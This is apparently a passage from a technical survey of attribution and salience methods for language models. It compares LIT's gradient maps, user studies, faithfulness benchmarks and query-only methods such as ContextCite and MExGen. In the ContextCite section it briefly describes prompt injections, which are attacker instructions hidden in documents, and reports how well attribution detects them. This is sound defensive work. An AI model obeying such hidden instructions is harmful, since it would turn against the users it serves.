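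Some prompts should have no fault, or have a problem that editing can't easily solve, such as Gemma's errors in arithmetic. The researchers could then count how often a map leads people to a false cause. They should also record how long people take and whether their corrected prompts work on new inputs. If half the developers found a fault without the map and 70 per cent did with it, the study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if each person worked on several prompts.

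The researchers would also have to check that each planted fault affects the model. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) has a suitable method, although it uses it to test whether models can tell which part of a prompt most affects their answers. The method divides a prompt into three parts, removes each in turn and counts how often the answer changes. In one example, a model solved a puzzle problem the same way five times. When the key quantities were removed, one of its five answers was different. One change in five could easily be chance, so a study of LIT would need more runs per prompt.

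The published Gemma cases show only one answer before each edit and one after. If Gemma's answers varied between runs and it advised against the quiche half the time with either prompt, there would still be a 25 per cent chance of seeing a bad answer before the edit and a good one after it.

People who write prompts face this problem too. When participants in the preliminary research for *Beyond One Output* (2026) compared versions of a prompt, they asked whether the differences they saw were meaningful or just noise. In the main study, 40 people therefore saw 20 outputs from each of two prompts.

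*What's the Difference?* (2025) describes a study closer to the one LIT needs. Fifty people recruited online looked for a difference between two groups of ten short texts written by a language model. For some comparisons, chosen at random, they also saw a "token pattern", a hint about the wording that set the groups apart. Without the hint, fewer than 60 per cent noticed a difference in gender and only 25 per cent noticed a difference in crops. With it, more people noticed the differences, especially the one in crops. We can't conclude from this whether salience maps help, but it shows that a fairly small online study can measure the benefit of a debugging aid.

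### What users make of interpretability tools

Tenney, Mullins and Wexler, who all worked on LIT, have also studied potential users of such tools. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) is a qualitative study of 18 machine-learning practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. They struggled to formulate the problem, they depended on other people during an investigation, and their teams had no standard way of working.

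The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners and concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching about the methods while they work. This could be a problem for LIT, because understanding a sequence salience map requires knowing about summed scores, missing signs and teacher forcing.

The LIT team cites this study as evidence that people could understand salience results when they had a task to do. That is encouraging, but people can understand a salience map without finding the fault any sooner. The study of 18 practitioners had no controlled comparison, so it can't show whether these maps improve debugging.

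In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues measured more directly what people find. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise using census data and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. For one problem, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38.

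Five data scientists used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. Six others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can read the model's behaviour from its charts. All eleven participants found an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed the problem with age. One participant couldn't explain the spike at 38 but still concluded that it "makes sense". The participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

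Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it about as ready for deployment. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and about two thirds of all respondents gave the model a high rating for deployment.

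Many participants also misunderstood the charts. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores meant in charts that explained a single prediction, the closest equivalent to a salience map. More than half didn't understand these charts at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

These results come from tables of data and bar charts, so they may not apply fully to coloured prompts. The survey participants also couldn't run the model, whereas LIT users can edit a text and see the result, though this helps only if they doubt the explanation enough to test it. The first 11 people could explore the data and model in a notebook, and they still missed more than half of the problems.

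More people now use explanation tools than when Kaur and colleagues did their study. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of industry practice, finds that since 2023 practitioners have increasingly adopted these tools and adapted methods such as SHAP and LIME to their needs, but that they still lack support in using the tools effectively and appropriately.

### How people read coloured text

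Even an accurate salience map can mislead if people misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues asked crowd workers without special training to judge how important words were according to a salience display. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure to the displays affected their ratings. Adjusting the display could correct for word length and repeated exposure.

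*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the experiment with sentences from Wikipedia instead of restaurant reviews, and with SHAP instead of Integrated Gradients as the salience method. Word length and capital letters again affected people's ratings, even when the scores were random.

These studies cast doubt on the LIT team's impression that long segments didn't distort what users saw in its own examples. The crowd workers judged single words, so the effect could be larger or smaller for whole sentences. Developers may also read the colours more carefully than untrained people do. Even so, the experiments are stronger evidence than the team's informal impression.

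### Recent studies with language models

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a tool that pairs several kinds of analysis with explanations written by another AI model. One page shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token in a seven-billion-parameter language model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried the tool for about an hour and gave the heatmap a median score of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study.

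The students still answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, and even the novices averaged 95 per cent. Eidt and Feldhus credit the written explanations with reducing the gap between novices and experts, but every student had access to the explanations, so there was no group without them for comparison. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the researchers checked the explanations' statements about the heatmaps against the underlying scores, between 8 and 13 per cent failed, depending on the salience method. This check can't show whether the scores were faithful to the model.

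The study closest to the Gemma cases is *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that lets users divide a prompt into segments themselves. The tool removes segments in many combinations, requests ten replies for each version and estimates how much each segment affects the answer. Users can therefore separate a phrase such as "signature and only dish" from the rest of a long sentence, whereas in LIT they would have to write a regular expression.

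Ten people who had never worked with attribution used CafGa to explain answers to five kinds of task, including a few-shot prompt modelled on the LIT team's example. The six with machine learning experience rated the tool 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while the four without it gave a rating of 3.0. But the novices rated the tool slightly higher for helping them understand the model, at 6.3 compared with 5.8. Given Kaur and colleagues' results, high ratings from people who found a tool difficult are weak evidence that they understood it.

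Four other experts then chose between these handmade explanations and those from two automatic methods. They preferred the handmade ones 64 per cent of the time overall, but only 50 per cent for the few-shot prompt, where one automatic method did equally well. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. They asked the experts which explanation was most helpful, but didn't measure whether it helped anyone find or fix a fault in a prompt.

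## Do gradient-based scores hold up on large generative models?

The best evidence for Grad L2 Norm comes from BERT, which had about 110 million parameters and chose one label per text. The smallest of the original Gemma models has more than 20 times as many parameters and writes whole replies. Researchers tested both of LIT's sequence salience methods on that Gemma model with classification tasks, and the methods usually beat a random ranking. But the advantage was small for the instruction-tuned version, the one developers write prompts for. Models that write out their reasoning add another problem, because a salience map for the answer may highlight the reasoning instead of the prompt.

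### What could go wrong

The gradient combines the slopes of every layer between the output and the embeddings. In a very deep network, it can change almost at random when the input barely changes, which researchers call *gradient shattering*. The gradient at one point is then a poor guide to how the output would change if a word were removed.

Long prompts worsen the bias towards long segments, since 2,000 irrelevant tokens scoring 0.001 each add up to 2. A long prompt may also contain the same fact twice, so that deleting either copy alone doesn't change the output, even if the output depends heavily on that fact.

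A long target span mixes many predictions, whose gradients can cancel or mostly reflect the tokens the model was least sure of.

A model's output also depends on the text it has already generated, which LIT treats as fixed. A salience map for the word "Avoid" in Gemma's response may therefore give a high score to the analysis Gemma wrote just before it and a low score to the customer's line about eggs.

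### AttnLRP's changes to the gradient calculation

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, tried to improve the backward calculation itself. Their method is a form of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). It starts with the model's score for the chosen token and passes that amount back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The amount that each input receives is its *relevance*. The rule for dividing it depends on the operation:

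- In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. If an output of 10 came from contributions of 6 and 4, a relevance of 5 splits into 3 and 2.
- An activation function with one input and one output passes all its relevance back unchanged.
- Where attention multiplies a weight by a value, each gets half.
- Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If *x*ᵢ is a score, *s*ᵢ the resulting weight and *R*ᵢ that weight's relevance, the score receives *x*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *R*ⱼ).
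- A normalisation step, which rescales a token's numbers to a standard size, passes relevance back unchanged.

Grad·Input can go wrong at normalisation. Suppose a token's numbers are (3, 4). Dividing them by their root mean square, about 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). Doubling them to (6, 8) would give the same result, so the Grad·Input scores for each output number add up to zero. For the first output number, the 3 scores +0.54 and the 4 scores −0.54. AttnLRP's normalisation rule treats the divisor as a constant, so it gives 0.85 to the 3 and nothing to the 4.

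LIT adds up these products within each token, so a step like this can wipe out a token's score. The loss isn't total in a full model, because later layers add other numbers to the embedding before they rescale it. Still, this loss may explain Grad·Input's poor record on transformers better than noisy gradients do. It would also fit the method's good results on an LSTM, which typically has no such step. Achtibat and colleagues blame noisy gradients for gradient methods' low scores, but they also report that the noise was obvious in image models and not visible in language models.

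They used a *deletion test* to compare the methods. They replaced the tokens' embeddings with zeros one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the model's logit for its original prediction. They then repeated this starting with the least relevant. The faithfulness score is the average gap between the two curves:

(1/*N*) Σₖ [*f*(*k* least relevant tokens removed) − *f*(*k* most relevant tokens removed)]

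Here *N* is the number of steps. If the logit is 7 without the bottom half of the tokens and 2 without the top half, the gap at that point is 5. For a random ranking, the average gap should be about zero.

For two instruction-tuned models, they instead measured how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a passage.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews (gap) | Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia (gap) | Mixtral 8x7B, answer found | Flan-T5-XL, answer found |
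|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Grad·Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

On Wikipedia text, Grad·Input was barely distinguishable from random, since both figures have a standard error of 0.13. It did much better at finding answers, but that test assumes the model relied on the answer in the passage. Some Grad·Input maps for Flan-T5 looked inverted, so the team tried reversing the signs on a subset of the data, which didn't help. Wrong signs are a likely problem on BERT, but they can't be the whole explanation here.

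The comparison doesn't include Grad L2 Norm, so it is evidence against only one of LIT's two methods. It also suggests that AttnLRP could improve LIT's maps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes AttnLRP as Grad·Input with small changes to the backward rules. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, so a developer could probably write a LIT wrapper that applies these rules and still get a map quickly.

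### Why this word and not another?

Improving the backward pass doesn't help if the question is as broad as why the model predicted a word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Grad·Input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, in this case "from". That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which are equally grammatical.

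A *contrastive* explanation compares the chosen token with an alternative, called the *foil*. If *q*ₜ and *q*_f are the model's logits for the two tokens, the gradient for input token *i* is

**g***ᵢ = ∂(*q*ₜ − *q*_f)/∂**e**ᵢ

Suppose "from" has the gradient (0.6, 0.3) for both "barking" and "crying", while "dog" has (0.2, 0.1) for "barking" and (−0.1, 0.1) for "crying". An ordinary Grad L2 Norm map for "barking" scores "from" at 0.67 and "dog" at 0.22, while the contrastive version scores them at 0 and 0.3. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking".

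The contrast also removes a weakness of LIT's loss-based scores, which shrink when the model is confident. The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the shared normalising term cancels. So the gradient needn't shrink as the chosen token's probability approaches 1.

Yin and Neubig tested their method on pairs of sentences in which one word decides the grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of pair, contrastive maps generally matched the deciding words better than ordinary maps, which didn't always beat random scores. The improvement tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the target. That is encouraging for prompts, although the test used only single short sentences.

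Yin and Neubig also asked people to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and report that contrastive explanations significantly improved the guesses. They left gradient norms out of this study, partly because norms can't show direction and partly because norms had ranked the deciding words less well than the other methods. The ranking on BERT was the reverse, although Yin and Neubig added up the gradient's absolute values, whereas LIT takes its length.

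These findings come from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, both small and old by current standards. The grammar test also measures whether a map highlights the word that should matter, which may not be the word the model used.

### Is deleting words a fair test?

Deletion tests come closer to measuring what a model used, but they have the same flaw on generative models as on classifiers, because text with gaps is unfamiliar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to such text depends partly on its prior tendencies and its random starting weights. Two models trained on the same data could agree on every ordinary text but disagree on text with gaps. The same salience method might then pass the test on one model and fail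 on the other.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how serious this is for Gemma in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They used two versions of the first-generation 2B model, one instruction-tuned and one they had fine-tuned for classification. They calculated the probability each version assigned to 200 original film-review sentences, and counted an edited sentence as abnormal if it was less probable than 99 per cent of those. They then removed the tokens with the highest gradient norms.

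| How they removed the tokens | Abnormal texts, fine-tuned Gemma | Abnormal texts, instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Replacing them with a mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Blocking attention to them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Having another language model fill the gaps | 0.4–1.1% | 1.4–8.3% |

The problem therefore hardly affected the fine-tuned version but was severe for the instruction-tuned one. On the instruction-tuned model, it also made the ranking of the salience methods inconsistent unless another language model filled the gaps.

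This casts some doubt on AttnLRP's results with Llama 2, especially for next-word prediction, where the model wasn't fine-tuned for the task. Measuring the gap between two deletion curves should help, because both curves come from damaged texts. But deleting the most relevant tokens may distort a text more or less than deleting the least relevant ones, so the test itself could make a result look better or worse than it should.

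### Tests on Gemma

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then used the gap-filling approach to compare salience methods. They masked the 10 per cent of a text's tokens that a method ranked highest, and an editor model trained for the task filled the gaps to favour the runner-up label. If Gemma's prediction didn't change, they masked 20 per cent, continuing up to 50 per cent. A faithful method should rank the important tokens near the top, so it is better if the prediction changes with a lower percentage masked.

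The test includes contrastive versions of both LIT methods. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked, averaged over three editor models.

| Method | Fine-tuned, short reviews | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, news | Instruction-tuned, short reviews | Instruction-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad L2 Norm | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
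| Grad·Input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

Grad L2 Norm's good results on BERT carried over to a much larger transformer when it was fine-tuned to classify reviews. On short reviews, Grad L2 Norm beat random by 11 percentage points. Its lead fell to about 3 points on the instruction-tuned model, and on news articles neither LIT method beat random. Grad·Input did slightly better than Grad L2 Norm when the instruction-tuned model classified IMDB reviews, so which method does better depends on the model and the task.

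The 50 per cent limit probably hides some of the differences. Because masking rises in steps of 10, an average near 45 means that at least half the texts reached the limit, and the test doesn't measure how much more masking they would have needed. Integrated Gradients also used only five steps, which is usually too few for accurate scores. All the tasks required a single label, so the results don't cover a recommendation or an explanation several sentences long.

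*Noiser* (Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2, the next generation, on text continuation. One task was to complete facts, such as which sport LeBron James plays, and another was to write ten more tokens of a Wikipedia article. Each reported number is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's result to the result of random scores, so anything above zero is better than random.

| Method | 2B, facts | 9B, facts | 2B, articles | 9B, articles |
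|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad·Input | 0.52 | 1.03 | 1.58 | 2.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 4.11 |
| Hiding parts of the input | 0.53 | 0.52 | 2.72 | 4.93 |
| Noiser | 1.44 | 2.18 | 4.25 | 7.15 |

Noiser, the team's own method, adds noise to each token's embedding and measures how much the prediction's probability falls. The comparison didn't include Grad L2 Norm. A third task was to link related words across a distracting sentence, but for eight of the nine older methods, the published results are identical for the two Gemma sizes. This looks like a copying error, so those figures are best ignored.

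Grad·Input looks much better here than it did on Llama 2, where it barely beat random. On average across six models, it beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks. The two results come from different models and different tests. Madani and colleagues used *soft masking*, which *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed as a way to avoid the damage done by removing whole tokens. Soft masking hides random parts of each token's embedding, and the token's score determines how much is hidden.

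Soft masking can favour a method because it keeps more of the input, even if it hasn't identified the tokens that matter. The test keeps more of a token the higher its score, then checks whether the prediction stays the same. A method that gives every token 0.9 will keep about 90 per cent of the input, far more than one that gives a single vital token 0.9 and the rest 0.1. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies this flaw and proposes comparing methods only when they retain the same amount of information. Soft masking may also favour Noiser, because both work by partly corrupting embeddings.

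*ICE* (2026) found that, across seven models and six languages, faithfulness results depended on how the researchers altered the text. The choice of salience method also mattered less on long texts, with differences below 2.1 per cent on IMDB reviews and 11.8 per cent on short texts. A method that leads on single sentences may therefore not keep its lead on a prompt of several pages. A model's confidence didn't predict whether its scores were faithful, so a developer can't use a confident answer as a sign that the scores are reliable.

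### Following an answer back through the reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate thoughts before they answer. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), the final response is often a highly condensed version of those thoughts. A map could therefore correctly show that the answer depends on the last line of the reasoning but do little to help a developer decide which part of the prompt to change.

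*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that traces influence through the generated text. CAGE first scores how much each piece of generated text depends on everything before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each piece's scores add up to 1. Finally, it follows every path back to the prompt.

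Suppose a restaurant prompt has two relevant parts, and the scores are:

| Text to explain | "Can't eat eggs" | Formatting instruction | Model's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0.90 | 0.10 | n/a |
| Recommendation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

A map of direct influence on the recommendation would rank the formatting instruction above the customer's restriction. CAGE adds the indirect influence. The restriction gets 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77, while the instruction gets 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.23, so the order reverses. For longer replies, if **A** is the matrix of direct scores, the total influence is

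**A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹

where **A**² covers paths with one intermediate stop, **A**³ those with two, and **I** is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying salience methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and report average improvements of up to 40 per cent. But the method makes strong assumptions. It discards evidence against an output, which Grad·Input can show, and assumes that influence multiplies along a chain. It also scales the influences on each generated word to sum to 1, even if the model would have written that word after almost any prompt. CAGE needs scores for each generated sentence instead of just the target, so it would slow down LIT's interactive maps.

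*Tokengeist* (2026), which uses scores based on attention rather than gradients, shows that direct scoring can miss most of the sources of a reply in conversations with AI agents. On the TauBench dataset, direct scoring found 18 per cent of the earlier turns that were the true sources, while tracing back turn by turn found 87 per cent. Direct scoring tended to stop at an intermediate turn.

Another approach is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability of a model's complete response twice, once with the original prompt and once with chosen prompt tokens replaced by end markers. It then divides the difference in log probability among those tokens. An ordinary gradient can't do this reliably, because the replacement is a large change.

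DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs. For the saturated function in which *f* rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0. The line from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 has a slope of 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance gives the correct change of 1. DeltaTrace applies this idea to every operation in the model and combines the slopes in one backward pass:

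score(*i*) = **m**ᵢ · (**e**ᵢ − **e**_end)

where **m**ᵢ contains the combined slopes for token *i* and **e**_end is the end marker's embedding. The scores add up to the measured difference.

Liang and colleagues ran deletion tests on Qwen3-8B using 13 tasks that involve finding facts in long passages, combining facts or solving maths problems. The table shows three of these tasks, and lower scores are better.

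| Method | HotpotQA (combining facts) | MATH | MoreHopQA (combining facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing the input | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.349 | 0.128 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.070 |

FlashTrace, which also follows influence through a response of many tokens, beat AttnLRP on all 13 tasks. So AttnLRP, which did best at explaining a single word on Llama 2, was mediocre at explaining long reasoning. DeltaTrace had the lowest (best) score on ten tasks, but FlashTrace did better on the three that asked the model to look up several items at once. The comparison includes neither of LIT's methods. Prompts full of end markers are unlike ordinary text, so the earlier objection to deletion tests applies here too.

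LIT users can apply part of this idea by selecting the whole reply, including the reasoning, as the target span. The salience map then includes the prompt's influence on the reasoning. But it also includes the prompt's influence on every other part of the reply, so a formatting instruction could easily score higher than the fact that decided the answer.

Users should also be careful when interpreting a dark sentence in the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences, typically ones where the model plans or backtracks, have an outsized influence on what follows. But *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning in English can be misleading. A high score for "wait, check the eggs again" would show that the later text depends on those tokens, but not that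 the model checked anything.

There seems to be no published test of Grad L2 Norm or Grad·Input on Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does apply attribution to the reasoning of a 26B Gemma 4 model. Its limit of 16,384 tokens is 32 times the limit in Google's LIT codelab. The study had to leave out reasoning that exceeded the available memory, probably including some of the longest examples. A developer using gradients to explain a current reasoning model is likely to face the same memory constraint.

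## What can be learned about a model that can only be queried?

Gemini and many of the other strongest models run only on their providers' servers. Outsiders can send a prompt and read the reply, but they can't calculate gradients. They can still change the prompt, run the model again and compare the replies. Most query-only methods automate this process. They differ mainly in how many runs they need and whether they need the probability of a reply as well as its text.

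### What LIT can do with Gemini

Mullins described LIT's connection to Gemini as "generation only", so users get no salience map. According to PAIR, LIT can display generated replies, highlight how they differ from a reference text and calculate BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that text. Users can also make side-by-side comparisons and work with edited copies of a prompt, whatever the model. Google's guide to prompt debugging with LIT, updated in January 2026, includes tutorials for analysing Gemma but none for Gemini.

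A developer could still use LIME with Gemini by writing a custom wrapper that turns the replies into a number. For the restaurant prompt, the wrapper could send each version to Gemini 20 times and return the share of replies that advise against the dish. LIT could then treat Gemini as a regression model and run LIME on it. With 100 altered prompts, one explanation would take 2,000 calls.

### The cost of removing text

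Testing a 50-sentence prompt by removing one sentence at a time takes 51 calls, including one for the original prompt. This leave-one-out test misses effects that appear only when several sentences are removed together, such as the influence of a fact stated twice.

Testing every combination of sentences is impractical. Fifty sentences have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and testing them all at one call per second would take about 36 million years. Practical methods test a small sample of combinations and use a simple model to estimate the rest.

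### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding which sentences in a supplied text led a model to write a particular statement. The method makes altered copies of the text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each copy, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement. It then looks for weights that fit

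log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights are the salience scores. The left side, the log-odds of the statement, can take any value, so it suits a sum better than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1. If removing a sentence always cuts *p* from 0.9 to 0.1, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to −2.2, and the sentence gets a weight of about 4.4.

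This is close to LIME, but ContextCite counts every altered copy equally instead of favouring those most like the original. It also uses *LASSO*, a fitting method that adds a penalty of λ Σ|*w*ᵢ| and so sets many weights to exactly zero. That suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

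ContextCite needs output probabilities because it has the model score the original statement after each change to the text, much as LIT does with teacher forcing. Some interfaces return probabilities for the tokens a model has just written, but ContextCite needs one that can also score text the user supplies. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which scores each prompt token, also relies on next-token probabilities.

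Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for answering questions and one for summarising news. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log probability fell. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of similarity in meaning. Leave-one-out needs about five times as many calls on the dataset of Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences.

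The comparison also covered both of LIT's sequence salience methods, gradient norm and Grad·Input. The main gradient baseline summed the absolute values of each gradient's components. LIT's gradient norm, which uses the gradient's length instead, worked slightly less well, and Grad·Input was less effective than the gradient norm. The test favours ContextCite, because the test measures the effects of removing sentences and ContextCite fits its scores to those effects. But a developer deciding which sentence to delete from a prompt needs to know those effects.

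ContextCite can also help find *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim that it ranked the hidden text first more than 95 per cent of the time, but their detailed results are less consistent. The detection rate was about 99 per cent for 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, compared with 90 per cent for handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini and 85 per cent for computer-optimised ones. The two Phi-3-mini datasets had only about 20 examples each.

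In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite seems to have found the real cause.

### When the linear model fails

ContextCite's formula adds up the effects of separate sentences, so it can misjudge sentences that repeat the same information. Suppose two sentences both state that the customer can't eat eggs, and the probability of "Avoid" is 0.95 if either is present and 0.05 if neither is. Leave-one-out scores each sentence zero. Random removal takes both out of a quarter of the copies, so without the LASSO penalty each would get a weight of about 2.9. These weights correctly predict the effect of removing both sentences but wrongly predict that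 removing only one would have an effect.

If ten sentences repeat the same fact, random removal takes out all ten in only one of 1,024 copies on average. A run of 32 copies has about a 3 per cent chance of including such a copy, so it would probably miss the fact's influence completely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest setting aside a few altered copies to check whether the weights predict them correctly. They also point out that removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", "he" refers to Charlie, but deleting the second sentence makes it refer to John.

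### MExGen and text-only models

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues designed MExGen for long prompts and for models that may return only text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), they turn each reply into a number by comparing it with the original reply. In the leave-one-out version, the score of sentence *s* is

score(*s*) = *S*(original reply) − *S*(reply without *s*)

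where *S* measures similarity to the original reply. MExGen has five ways to calculate *S* from text alone. One compares embeddings of the two replies, and another, BERTScore, compares their tokens using BERT's embeddings. Others use separate language models, for example to judge whether one reply implies the other. A sixth way uses the model's own output probabilities, and the team recommends it when they are available.

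Two outputs can have similar embeddings even when they differ in the way a developer cares about. "Avoid the quiche, which contains eggs" and "Try the quiche, which contains eggs" differ by one word, so their embeddings could easily be very similar. If only the recommendation matters, it is safer to count how often the model gives each one.

MExGen first scores large units, such as paragraphs or sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. Its *C-LIME* method fits a linear model, as LIME does, but bases the number of altered prompts on the number of units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give ten per unit as an example. At that rate, scoring every word in 50 sentences of 20 words each would take 10,000 model calls, while scoring only the sentences takes 500. Splitting the top two sentences into words leaves 48 sentences and 40 words, which take another 880 calls, for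 a total of 1,380. However, MExGen may never examine a crucial word in a low-scoring sentence.

| Method | Needs output probabilities? | Calls for 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | 51 |
| ContextCite | Yes | 32 or more |
| MExGen with C-LIME | No | About 500 at ten per sentence |
| Every combination | No | About 1.1 quadrillion |

C-LIME also limits how many units it changes at once, so it can miss facts that appear many times. *L-SHAP*, another MExGen option, tests each unit only in combination with its neighbours, so it may miss a fact that appears at both the start and the end of a prompt.

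Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by removing the highest-ranked text, up to 20 per cent of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. Higher numbers in the table are better. *PartitionSHAP*, the main competitor, is the default method for text in a widely used explanation library.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
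| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Only the Flan-UL2 rows test the text-only setting, because the team queried this 20-billion-parameter model through an interface that did not return probabilities. In both rows, C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP by only about one point, and leave-one-out did worse than PartitionSHAP. The larger gains came from DistilBart, a much smaller model whose probabilities were available. The results support MExGen but are weak evidence that it has a large advantage on closed models.

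The team also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Significantly more of them thought BERTScore explained a summary better than output probabilities did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that seeing only a model's text output may sometimes be no disadvantage. But the participants judged how faithful the explanations seemed, and probabilities gave the most consistent results in the automated tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) later used MExGen on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, scoring their answers with probabilities.

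### Random differences between runs

A model that samples its replies can answer the same prompt in different ways. Suppose a recommendation changes by chance in 10 per cent of runs. A leave-one-out test with one reply per version would then flag about five of the 50 sentences even if none of them mattered. With 20 replies per version, the test needs 1,020 calls instead of 51. ContextCite avoids most of these extra calls because it reads a reply's probability directly instead of estimating it from samples.

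*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a method that measures this variation. It replaces a word with others that have similar embeddings and collects several replies to each version. It then compares two averages:

effect = average similarity among the original replies − average similarity between original and edited replies

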